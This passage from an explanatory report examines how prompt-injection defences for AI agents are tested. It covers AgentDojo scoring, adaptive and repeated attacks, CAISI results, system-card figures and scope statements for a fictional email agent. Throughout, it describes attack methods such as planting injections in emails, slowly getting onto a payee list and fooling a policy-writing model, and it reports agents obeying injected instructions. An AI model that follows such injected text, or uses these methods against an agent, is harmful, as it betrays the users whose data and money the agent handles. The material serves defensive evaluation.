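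Under the standard attack, Progent also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 45% to 27%, and it needed about fifteen times as many model calls.

### An output filter and 15,000 attacks

Deep, Emmons and colleagues draw on many more attacks to argue for rules outside the model. They gave a chatbot a system prompt containing three secrets, such as a database access ID, and had an attacking model try to extract them. Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both the chatbot and the attacker. The attacker sent ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds, rewriting the prompts that had come closest to succeeding and trying new strategies when it stopped making progress.

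Defences that looked good after 25 rounds failed later. A filter on the user's input failed after 39 rounds, a rule never to reveal credentials after 49, and security instructions placed at both ends of the prompt after 277. The only defence that never leaked was an output filter, application code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. It held both alone and combined with the other defences. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

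This is weaker evidence than it seems. The filter checked replies for exact pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring software checked for much the same thing. Both would have missed a secret that the model encoded or spelled out letter by letter, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The zero shows that the filter worked as intended, but secrets could have leaked without being counted.

The study also has little to do with actions, because the attacker was the user and the chatbot had no tools. Filtering for three known strings is simple, but no list of forbidden strings would separate the payments a user wants from those an attacker wants. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that tests AI systems, and the paper recommends its tools. The paper's simplest advice, to keep passwords out of prompts, doesn't depend on the experiment, since a model can't reveal a password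 it was never given.

### Do these defences need adaptive tests too?

Research on image classifiers showed that it is hard to know how well a defence works until someone has tried to break that specific defence. This also applies to defences outside the model, but less to some parts than to others. If software blocks every call to a mail tool, rewording a malicious email won't help an attacker, because the software never reads the email. An engineer can check such a rule by reading the code.

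The evidence so far fits this. Adapting the attack made a large difference against PIGuard but hardly any against Progent, ROPE and CaMeL, which is a good reason to prefer the latter three for an agent that can send mail or spend money. The exact figures are less trustworthy, because none of these attackers was as strong as the swarm that Google ran in 2026, and none tried to do harm using only the calls that the policy allowed. Narisetty and colleagues name such an attack as the obvious next experiment.

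A good adaptive test would therefore show the attacker the policy and let them look for gaps. The attacker could try to influence the model that writes the rules, word a request so that a busy user approves it, or hide data in something the agent is allowed to send. If the policy lets the agent pay anyone on the user's list of payees, the best attack may be to get onto that list with a small, genuine-looking bill and wait a month before exploiting it. A tester who resets the agent after every attempt would never find that attack.

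## What an attack success rate measures

Most agent benchmarks reset the agent after every attempt because separate runs are easy to count. The tester then reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of attacked tasks in which the attacker reached their goal. A weak test affects this rate differently from accuracy under attack, the usual measure for image classifiers, even though the two look like opposites.

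Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images in several ways, and 600 keep their correct labels through every attack, so the accuracy under attack is 60%. Adding a weak attack can't raise that figure, because the 400 images mislabeled under other attacks still count as errors.

An agent's attack success rate is often an average over all attempts, so including weak attacks makes the agent look safer. Suppose one injection works in 40 of 100 attempts, and the tester adds 900 attempts with a second injection that never works. The rate drops from 40% to 4%, although the agent is as vulnerable as before.

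### How AgentDojo scores a run

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds each of its four settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking) as an ordinary program that stores data, such as an inbox or an account balance. The agent's tools are functions that read or change that data. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. The banking setting, for example, has 16 tasks and nine goals, which makes 144 test cases.

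In each run, the software puts the attacker's text into an email, file or web page, gives the agent the user's request, and lets it call tools until it stops. Two short programs then check the outcome. One checks whether the agent did the user's task, using the agent's answer and a comparison of the data before and after the run. The other checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for instance whether the agent emailed the user's Facebook security code to the attacker.

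Some earlier benchmarks used a language model to judge the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

Fixed checks can also miss harm when an attack partly succeeds. One of the travel goals is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. Its success rate against GPT-4o was 0%, but the agent often did one of the two. An attack that leaked the user's data without booking the hotel would count as a failure.

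A low rate can also mean that the agent is too incompetent to carry out the attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task.

### What the simulation leaves out

AgentDojo places the attacker's text where the agent will read it, whereas a real attacker must first get an agent to read it. If 1% of shopping agents open a planted page and the injection works on 20% of those, it hijacks 0.2% of all shopping agents. AgentDojo's attack also addressed the user and the model by name. Using the wrong user's name cut its success rate on GPT-4o from 45.8% to 23.2%, so an attacker who has to guess the name is at a disadvantage.

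Other omissions make AgentDojo too easy on the agent. Each run contains one user task, so an attacker can't instruct the agent to wait for a later task that gives it the right tools. The agents in the first version handled only text. The simulated office lacks the kind of automatic web request that let data out in EchoLeak. However, the simulated bank also has no fraud department to stop a strange payment, which makes attacks easier, so it is hard to say whether a rate measured on AgentDojo is higher or lower than the rate for a real product.

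The attack success rate also depends on the mix of tasks in the test. In one defence, the agent chose which tools it needed before it read any outside text, and could use only those. This cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%, largely because many of the users' tasks only required reading, while the attacker needed to send or change something. In 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. That share would be higher for a product whose users mostly ask it to send emails, so the same defence would protect them less.

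Benchmarks also change while keeping their names. By June 2026, Hofer and colleagues described AgentDojo as having over 900 combinations of task and goal. According to *StepGuard* (2026), the newer benchmark AgentDyn includes longer tasks and helpful third-party instructions, so an agent can't do well by ignoring every instruction it reads.

### New attacks on the same agent

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed how much the choice of attacks matters. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an AgentDojo agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to the benchmark's standard attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

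CAISI's staff and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. The best one succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had set aside for testing. The new attacks also worked well in the other three settings without being adjusted for them. The agent and the benchmark were the same throughout, so the 11% mainly reflected how old the earlier attacks were.

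CAISI also fixed bugs in AgentDojo's test cases and added more serious goals, such as getting the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address. The average success rate across five goals was 57%. That average gave equal weight to sending a harmless email and to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The agent rarely completed the ransom attack but often ran the malicious program, and an attacker who can run a program on someone's computer can do much more from there.

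### One attempt or a hundred

When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. If every attempt has the same chance p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With p = 1%, this gives a 63% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts. But suppose an attack always works on one user in a hundred and never on the other 99. The average success rate is still 1% for a single attempt, and it stays at 1% after 100 attempts on each user, because repeating the attack doesn't help against the other 99.

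Real agents fall between these two cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen, without extra safeguards. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model tested | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
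|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success every time, and by more as the number of attempts grows, presumably because some scenarios are much harder than others. But it can underestimate the success of an attacker who learns from failures, as Google's swarm did, because such an attacker has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

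Some researchers remove the randomness to make their results repeatable. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared 13 models on AgentDojo with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to zero. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it hides most of what an attacker could gain by sending the same email again.

The same results can produce very different success rates depending on whether attempts or models are counted. In the second Gray Swan competition, about 3% of attempts succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants broke all 13 models at least once, a success rate of 100% per model. The rate per attempt is more useful to an attacker who sends one email each to 10,000 strangers. The chance that at least one attempt works matters more to a company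 whose payments agent reads email from the same fraudster every day.

Developers don't always report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of environments where at least one attempt succeeds. In a 2025 test of browser agents, Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts per environment but reported the share of all attacks that worked, which was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That figure could reflect many successful attacks in a few environments or one or two in most of them.

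### When no attack succeeds

If a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. The largest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result comes from solving

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 ,$$

which gives p ≈ 1%. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 attempts would fail about 5% of the time, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of attempts. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

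The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios for Claude Opus 5. If those scenarios are treated as a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate in similar scenarios is 2.3%. The result is very good, but it only weakly supports the headline.

The limit also applies only to attacks sampled in the same way as those in the test. Three hundred failures of last year's attacks put no limit on the success rate of a new attack. The jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's test is far outside any margin of error calculated from the old attacks.

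Counting rewordings as separate attempts causes a related error. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 versions each of ten ideas, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together. The tester has then effectively run ten trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%. Attack collections often contain many versions of the same idea, since people and automated attackers both reuse tricks that work.

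### Figures from two developers

AI companies publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) both include results on a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks that people wrote in its competitions. Both companies have since released newer models. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds.

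| Model | Anthropic's card, 1,130 attacks | OpenAI's card, 1,810 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |

In Anthropic's card, the attack success rates for a single attempt were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on.

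Opus 5 probably resists these attacks better than Astra, but the cards don't support a precise ratio, such as the fourfold difference between Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5%. Opus 5 had a bigger lead than Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model in both columns, even without extra safeguards. But Sol itself scored 20% in one column and 27% in the other. The attacks were different, and the version of Sol may have been too, since OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a difference comes from a change in the test or in the model.

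Both benchmarks are also static test sets. Anthropic's version contains attacks that worked on many models, so they are strong, but nobody designed them for Opus 5. Anthropic therefore adds tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. For coding agents, Shade practised against earlier models in 40 scenarios, then had 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models. The results below are for models that reason before they act. "Probes" are detectors that inspect tool outputs before the model acts on them.

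| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its 8,000 attempts against Opus 5, but it succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, Shade would have broken about 27 scenarios instead of 13, so the successes were concentrated in the easier ones. The concentration was even clearer when Opus 5 operated a computer through the screen, where Shade succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, all in one of 14 scenarios. If each scenario got the same number of attempts, the success rate in that one was about 7.6%.

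Such counts are noisy. With Mythos 5, Shade broke three more of the 40 scenarios when the probes were on than when they were off. A detector should hardly help the attacker, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

Anthropic calls this attacker "deliberately permissive", because a real one wouldn't know the scenarios or get hundreds of tries without anyone noticing. That is fair, but Shade was at a disadvantage in the coding test because it had practised on older models, whereas an attacker who can query Opus 5 could practise on it directly.

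OpenAI's main internal test uses GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. The success rate for indirect injections fell from 3.77% per attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% on Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra may have learned to resist that attacker's methods in particular. The Gray Swan attacks, which people wrote, are a better check on this, and Astra did much better than its predecessor on those too.

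Comparing one company's cards over time is not much easier. VentureBeat reported in February that Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In July, 7.03% of attempts against the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded. Claude may have become easier to attack, but a stronger attacker would explain the change just as well. Anthropic and OpenAI have also each retired older injection tests because their models had nearly perfect scores, so few tests have results covering a long period. VentureBeat compared four developers in the spring of 2026 and found that they differed in which injection tests they published.

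### Mistakes by the judge

Low success rates are especially sensitive to scoring errors, so scoring has to become more accurate as agents improve. Suppose an agent obeys the attacker in 50 of 10,000 runs, a true rate of 0.5%. A language model judges the runs and catches all 50, but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. That adds 199 false successes, so the tester reports about 2.5%, five times the true rate. If the agent obeyed the attacker in half the runs, the same judge would produce a rate of 51%, only one percentage point too high.

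A judge that misses a disguised theft makes a more dangerous error than one that raises a false alarm, because the missed theft makes the agent look safe. Checking the data after the agent finishes, as AgentDojo does, avoids this problem for attacks that trigger payments or emails, but not for attacks that make the agent slant a summary.

### Safe because it stopped working

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. A run can end in four ways, and the attack success rate separates only the two columns:

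| | Attacker fails | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does the user's task | Safe and useful | Harm that the user may not notice |
| Agent doesn't do the user's task | Safe but useless | Harm and an unfinished task |

Debenedetti and colleagues therefore report two other figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects (the top left cell).

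One defence they tested was a detector that aborted the whole task whenever it flagged something a tool had returned. It cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but its false alarms also stopped many harmless tasks. An aborted task counts as a failed attack, even if the attacker only wanted to stop the work. The same effect partly explains the low rates of the agents that He's group trained by imitation.

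### Simplified targets and real ones

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how misleading a simplified target can be, using language models to attack image classifiers. A language model agent received the description and code of a defence against adversarial images and had to write a program that broke the defence. The score was how often the defended classifier mislabelled the altered images, so scoring required no judge.

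Of the defence implementations in the benchmark, 51 come from published research. The team found them by filtering more than 600,000 papers and then trying to run the code, most of which no longer worked. The other 24 come from a self-study course, whose teachers had rewritten known defences to be as short and clear as possible. The underlying ideas were much the same in both groups, but the research code was messier.

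| Attacking agent | Success on course exercises | Success on research code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Best agent on research code | 54% | 21% |

The simplified test overstated both agents' abilities and ranked them in the wrong order, since the agent that did better on the exercises did worse on the real code. The agents' training data might have included published attacks on some of the defences, but Carlini and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because even giving the model the attack paper hardly improved its results.

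These scores are from March 2025, and language models have since become far better attackers, as Google's swarm showed. The scores therefore don't indicate what a current model could do to a defended classifier, and the gap between the two kinds of target may have narrowed. A similar comparison for agents would test attacks that work in AgentDojo's simulated inbox on a real mail assistant with filters, permissions and years of a real person's email.

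## What a security assessment should say about its scope

A company that reads about an attack success rate in a simulated inbox needs to know how that inbox differs from its own. Some of the most detailed advice on what testers should disclose comes from research on images. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues tell researchers who propose a defence to state a threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Researchers should then assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, design attacks for that defence, report the classifier's accuracy when it is not under attack, and release their code. The right test also depends on its purpose, since protecting one spam filter from outsiders requires a different test from measuring the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving car's vision system.

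The guide has a long checklist of common mistakes, but Carlini and colleagues call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy all of them, and one of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy them all. Their tests end when the classifier outputs a label, so the checklist doesn't cover tools, permissions or the damage a wrong output can do.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST. They treat predictive AI, which includes classifiers, separately from generative AI, which includes language models. In two paragraphs on agents, they explain that tools let a successful attacker run code or steal data, and that research on agent security is at an early stage. They tell researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and to measure its security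 and its drawbacks together. They don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, and following their advice is voluntary.

Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft successor to the earlier edition, replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. NIST (2026) announced on 9 November that the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a new index of these attacks, and invited comments until 18 December. Like the earlier edition, the draft is a taxonomy meant to inform future practice guides, so detailed rules for testing and reporting may not come until those guides are published.

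Other guidance covers parts of the job. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on how to choose a benchmark for a model or agent, run it, and report the results. CAISI says such tests can't meet every objective but are useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or resources. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published evaluation advice that leaves out red-team testing (in which testers attack the system), agents, and the interpretation of results. CAISI also asked in the Federal Register (2026) in January for examples and advice on securing agents, which it may use to write guidelines.

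OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, released a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. The list can help testers decide what to attack, but a tester could mark all ten risks as covered after one weak attempt at each. Anyone who wants to report an adaptive test of an agent still has to combine advice from several sources.

### Nine items for an agent

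| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version and surrounding software | The result may not hold for any other combination |
| Tools and permissions | They determine how much harm a misled model can do |
| Data channels the attacker can write to | The easiest way in may be one that nobody tried |
| Attacker's knowledge and budget | An agent that survives one blind attempt may fall to an informed attacker with a thousand |
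| Goals tested | An agent that never pays a stranger may still forward private mail |
| Counting unit | The same runs can give a low rate per attempt and a high rate per scenario |
| Effect on normal tasks | An agent can resist every attack by doing nothing |
| What was not tested | Readers may otherwise assume that the tester covered everything |
| Changes that void the result | Products change faster than testers can retest them |

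Some of these items are harder to fill in than they look. The examples below use Wrenpost, a fictional agent that reads tenants' emails, looks up contacts and sends replies for a letting agency.

A product's name is often not enough to identify what somebody tested. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, they used Qwen2.5-7B to write its policies, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o. They list this difference as a limit of their study, because a stronger policy writer might be harder to fool or open to different attacks. A single model can also come in several versions. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker can prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when quantised.

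The surrounding software can also contain the vulnerability. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) inspected machine-learning systems at Microsoft that had millions of users. They report in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that many of the vulnerabilities they found came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so more accurate models would not have removed them. For example, if one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models processed it anyway. Wrenpost would have a similar fault if its detector checked the text of each email but the agent also read the attachments.

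A tester can start listing the channels from the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues use. They trust the system prompt and what the user types, and treat everything else as possibly written by an attacker, including web pages, files, tool results, saved notes and messages from other agents. They add that trusting the user can be a mistake, because users sometimes paste in text from strangers. For Wrenpost, the list would include subject lines, attachments, calendar invitations and the names in the contact list. Senders choose their own display names, so if the software saves new senders as contacts, a stranger can write to the contact list.

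The attacker's budget includes the number of attempts, computing power, time, and what the attacker learns after each failure. Testing with random inputs can't replace testing against an attacker who searches for failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker searching for the failure might find it quickly.

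CAISI recommends reporting each attacker goal separately, along with the harm it would cause. An attack that rarely succeeds still matters if it would empty a company's file store. Narisetty and colleagues also propose counting how often the system asks the user for approval, since an agent that asks about every reply relies on the user's attention for its safety.

### When the answer is zero

An attack success rate of zero can mean that the agent resisted, that the attack never reached it, or that the agent could not do what the attacker wanted. Narisetty and colleagues got 0% on office tasks even with no defence, so they checked for a fault in their set-up, but the zero was genuine. In the run they describe, the model read the injected text in a calendar entry and carried on answering the user's question. It could also achieve three of the six attacker goals when someone asked it to directly.

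Carlini and colleagues suggest similar checks for image defences. The tester should confirm that the attack works on an undefended version of the same model, and that it succeeds more often when the attacker may change the image more. With a large enough change, it should succeed every time. Tests of agents have no such limit on the size of the change, but the tester can allow more attempts, reveal more about the defence, or switch the defence off. If the attack still never succeeds, the test may be faulty.

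### Gaps and expiry dates

A tester can list the parts of the system and the kinds of attack that the test left out, though not every attack that nobody tried. Chu's survey offers one way to look for gaps. It divides an agent into seven layers, including memory, tools and communication with other agents. It also divides attacks into four groups, by whether they act immediately, within a session, across sessions, or through something more lasting such as the model's weights. Of the 28 combinations, Chu found seven with no published defence, including three with documented attacks.

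Chu also claims to prove that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. This is a reason not to count a filter on incoming mail as protection against false entries already in the agent's memory. But many attacks pass through several layers, so an injected email may get past the mail filter and then fail at the payment tool.

Giving the reason for each gap is also useful. Narisetty and colleagues left out AgentDojo's travel tasks because their small model kept getting stuck in long loops, which made the tests too expensive. A reader can tell from this that they didn't drop the tasks because the defence did badly on them, but still doesn't know how Progent would do on travel with the same model.

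The last item, the changes that void the result, should cover anything that could open a new route or alter the model's behaviour. If Wrenpost's maker lets it read calendar invitations, the old result doesn't cover those invitations, even if the model is the same. A new system prompt or a looser policy can matter just as much. Maintenance that leaves the listed components unchanged needn't void the result, although a quick rerun of the old attacks would show whether something had broken.

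A result can also become outdated even if the product hasn't changed, because attackers improve. CAISI calls AI security evaluations "a continuously moving target". An expiry date gives the maker a reason to test again. Six months is a guess at the right period, but few results in this field have stayed informative for much longer.

### A rule for borrowed evidence

Researchers easily lose track of a finding's scope when they cite it. In a 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked some defences without adapting to them, solely to show that a few failed even this easy test. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues report that the two regret not making this purpose clear, and they discourage other researchers from citing the paper to justify tests against attackers who don't know about the defence. Such tests were a minimum, and passing one was never meant as evidence of security.

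A company that uses a finding from another system should do four things:

1. Name the system and the attack that the researchers studied.
2. List how its own system differs in the limits on the attacker's input, the attacker's goal, the attacker's access, and the consequences of success.
3. For each difference, give a test or an argument that the finding still holds.
4. If any difference has neither, call the finding a hypothesis about the new system.

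Wrenpost's maker might cite a paper about an image classifier trained on attacks. The classifier labels 60% of its test images correctly even when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the full range.

| | Image classifier | Wrenpost (fictional) | What bridges the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input limits | 8/255 per pixel value | Any text | Nothing |
| Goal | A wrong label | A tenant's bank details sent to the attacker | Nothing |
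| Access | The attacker sees the weights | The attacker sends emails and may get no reply | An argument |
| Consequence | A lower test score | Theft from a tenant | Nothing |

The access row doesn't need a test because the image attacker knew more than Wrenpost's attacker does. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence that withstands an attacker with white-box access also withstands one with less access, but the reverse isn't true. If the paper had tested only attackers who couldn't see the weights, and Wrenpost ran on a model with public weights, this row would need a test too.

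The input limits are the biggest obstacle. Evtimov and colleagues found that the usual image threat model, which assumes attackers make tiny changes to the input, was wrong for the systems they inspected. Most real attackers couldn't make such changes, and those who could change the input had no reason to keep the changes tiny. They concluded that no known defences, even those that hadn't been broken, offered guarantees against the most likely attacks. Their examples come mainly from vision, but the argument applies even more clearly to Wrenpost, because someone who writes to it can send any message.

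How the input reaches the model also matters. Evtimov and colleagues contrast a cloud service, where an attacker can upload a different picture, with a camera, where the attacker has to make a physical object or project an image onto the road. On video, physical adversarial objects often fooled the model in only some frames. A finding from the upload service would therefore make an attack on the camera look easier than it is, even if both used the same network.

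Wrenpost's maker can still take from the image paper the hypothesis that training on attacks might make the agent's model harder to mislead. To test it, the maker would train the model on injections and attack it adaptively before and after the training.

Evidence that one system is vulnerable applies more readily to similar systems than evidence that it is safe. If an injection worked on another mail agent with the same model and tools, Wrenpost's maker has good reason to worry and can check by sending the same text to Wrenpost. An injection's failure on the other agent is much weaker evidence that Wrenpost is safe, because an attacker can send different text.

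### One claim rewritten

Wrenpost's maker advertises it as "robust to adversarial attack and model theft". The evidence is the image paper and a test in which 300 published injections all failed. A scope statement based on that test might read:

> This example is fictional. In November 2026, the maker tested Wrenpost 3.2 with model build M4-1020, its standard system prompt and its injection detector. Wrenpost could read mail, search contacts and send mail without approval. Testers put 300 published injections in the bodies of incoming emails, tried each one once, and reset the inbox between attempts. The attacker did not know the user's request or adapt to failures. An attempt succeeded if it got a bank statement delivered to an outside address. No attempt succeeded with the detector on, and 41 did with it off. Wrenpost completed 81 of 100 ordinary tasks with the detector and 88 without.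 Nobody tested adaptive or repeated attacks, attachments, calendar invitations, saved notes, false replies to tenants, or theft of the model or system prompt. The result expires in May 2027, or sooner if the model, prompt, detector, tools, permissions or mail channels change.

Without the detector, 41 attacks succeeded, so the zero isn't due to a broken test. The detector seems to have stopped those 41, while the other 259 attacks failed even without it. A careful buyer would ask where the published list of attacks came from, because if the detector's developers trained it on the same list, the zero is much weaker evidence that the detector works. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defence with the attacks used to train it is likely to overstate its strength.

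The revised statement omits the image paper because it had no information about this product. It also omits the theft claim because the maker had no evidence for it. That claim was also unclear about whether "model theft" included theft of the system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues' index lists model extraction under predictive AI and prompt extraction under generative AI. It lists evasion, the category that includes adversarial examples, only under predictive AI, so the slogan describes an email agent in terms meant for classifiers.

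An advertisement has no room for 150 words, but it could use the shorter claim "Wrenpost withstood 300 known attacks in a test of email text" and link to the full statement. The same evidence supports this claim, though it is much less impressive than the original. A buyer who reads the statement would also notice that the agent can send mail without approval and that nobody tried an adaptive attack. Together, these are a reason to restrict the agent's outgoing mail or ask for another test.

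### Does disclosure help attackers?

A security assessment should list the channels it didn't test, even though the list might help an attacker. Carlini and colleagues address the general concern about helping attackers with Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. A secret is acceptable if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. The password for Wrenpost's mail server meets both conditions, but the detector's blind spots don't meet the second, because an attacker can buy a copy of Wrenpost and send it test emails.

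Secrecy has some value. Vassilev and colleagues list limiting public information about a system among the measures that may make attacks harder, though it can also hinder legitimate uses. MELON was harder to bypass when Nasr's group kept its workings from the attacking model, but it still failed about three times in four, so secrecy was not enough to rely on.

Security researchers usually publicly describe the kind of weakness they found but withhold working attacks until the vendor has had time to fix the problem. A scope statement can follow the same practice by leaving out successful injections, and the maker can give customers or auditors more detail in confidence. An attacker learns little from reading that nobody tested attachments, since anyone can send one and see what happens. If the maker thinks the gap is too dangerous to mention, it should stop the agent from opening attachments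 until someone has tested them.

### Do exclusions become excuses?

A maker could exclude every difficult attack and then claim a perfect result on the rest. Testing defences within their stated threat model seems to encourage this, because a very narrow claim is very hard to refute.

But Carlini and colleagues also require a security defence's threat model to describe a realistic attacker. A reader can check this by asking whether someone trying to steal from Wrenpost's tenants would use a route the test excluded. If anyone can send an attachment, the attacker has no reason to keep to the body of the email. The result for email bodies may still be correct, but it gives the letting agency little protection.

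Exclusions are less likely to be used as excuses if each one gives a reason and names whoever accepted the risk. "Attachments: not tested, because Wrenpost cannot open them" is a good exclusion, and an engineer can verify it. "Attachments: not tested for lack of time; the agency's director accepts the risk until January" is less reassuring but still honest. Vassilev and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to each organisation, so someone there has to decide, and an unexplained "out of scope" hides the fact that nobody did.

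### Does full testing cost too much?

It does, if "full" means every combination. Suppose Wrenpost has six channels and the tester considers five goals and three kinds of attacker. With 300 attempts for each combination, the test takes

$$6 \times 5 \times 3 \times 300 = 27{,}000$$

runs, and one change to the model could mean doing them all again. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial testing is often difficult and slow, and that researchers test new defences less rigorously as a result.

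Testers can write a scope statement without running a full test, because it only requires them to record what they did, which they should already know. They can then concentrate testing where a successful attack would do the most harm. Testing two channels and two goals with one well-informed, adaptive attacker would take 1,200 runs, and the statement would list everything else as untested. Removing a tool can also take less work than testing it. For example, if Wrenpost can't make payments, testers don't need to measure how often an attacker can trigger one.

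Evtimov and colleagues also discuss the work factor, the effort an attack requires. Since perfect security is usually impossible, defenders try to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. Even with full knowledge of Microsoft's systems, the researchers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, so they suggest that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs. This would help less against attacks sent by email, where an attacker can use a new address for every message and try a different victim each time.

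More testing can't rule out every attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. They still recommend testing because it can prevent many attacks and make the rest too difficult for most attackers, but they advise organisations with a lot at stake to take other measures as well.

A small test with a clear scope can be more useful than a large test with an unclear one. Narisetty and colleagues list the limits of their small study and explain that "the defense held" means only that it "held against this test". These limits show someone with a stronger model and a better attack what to test next.
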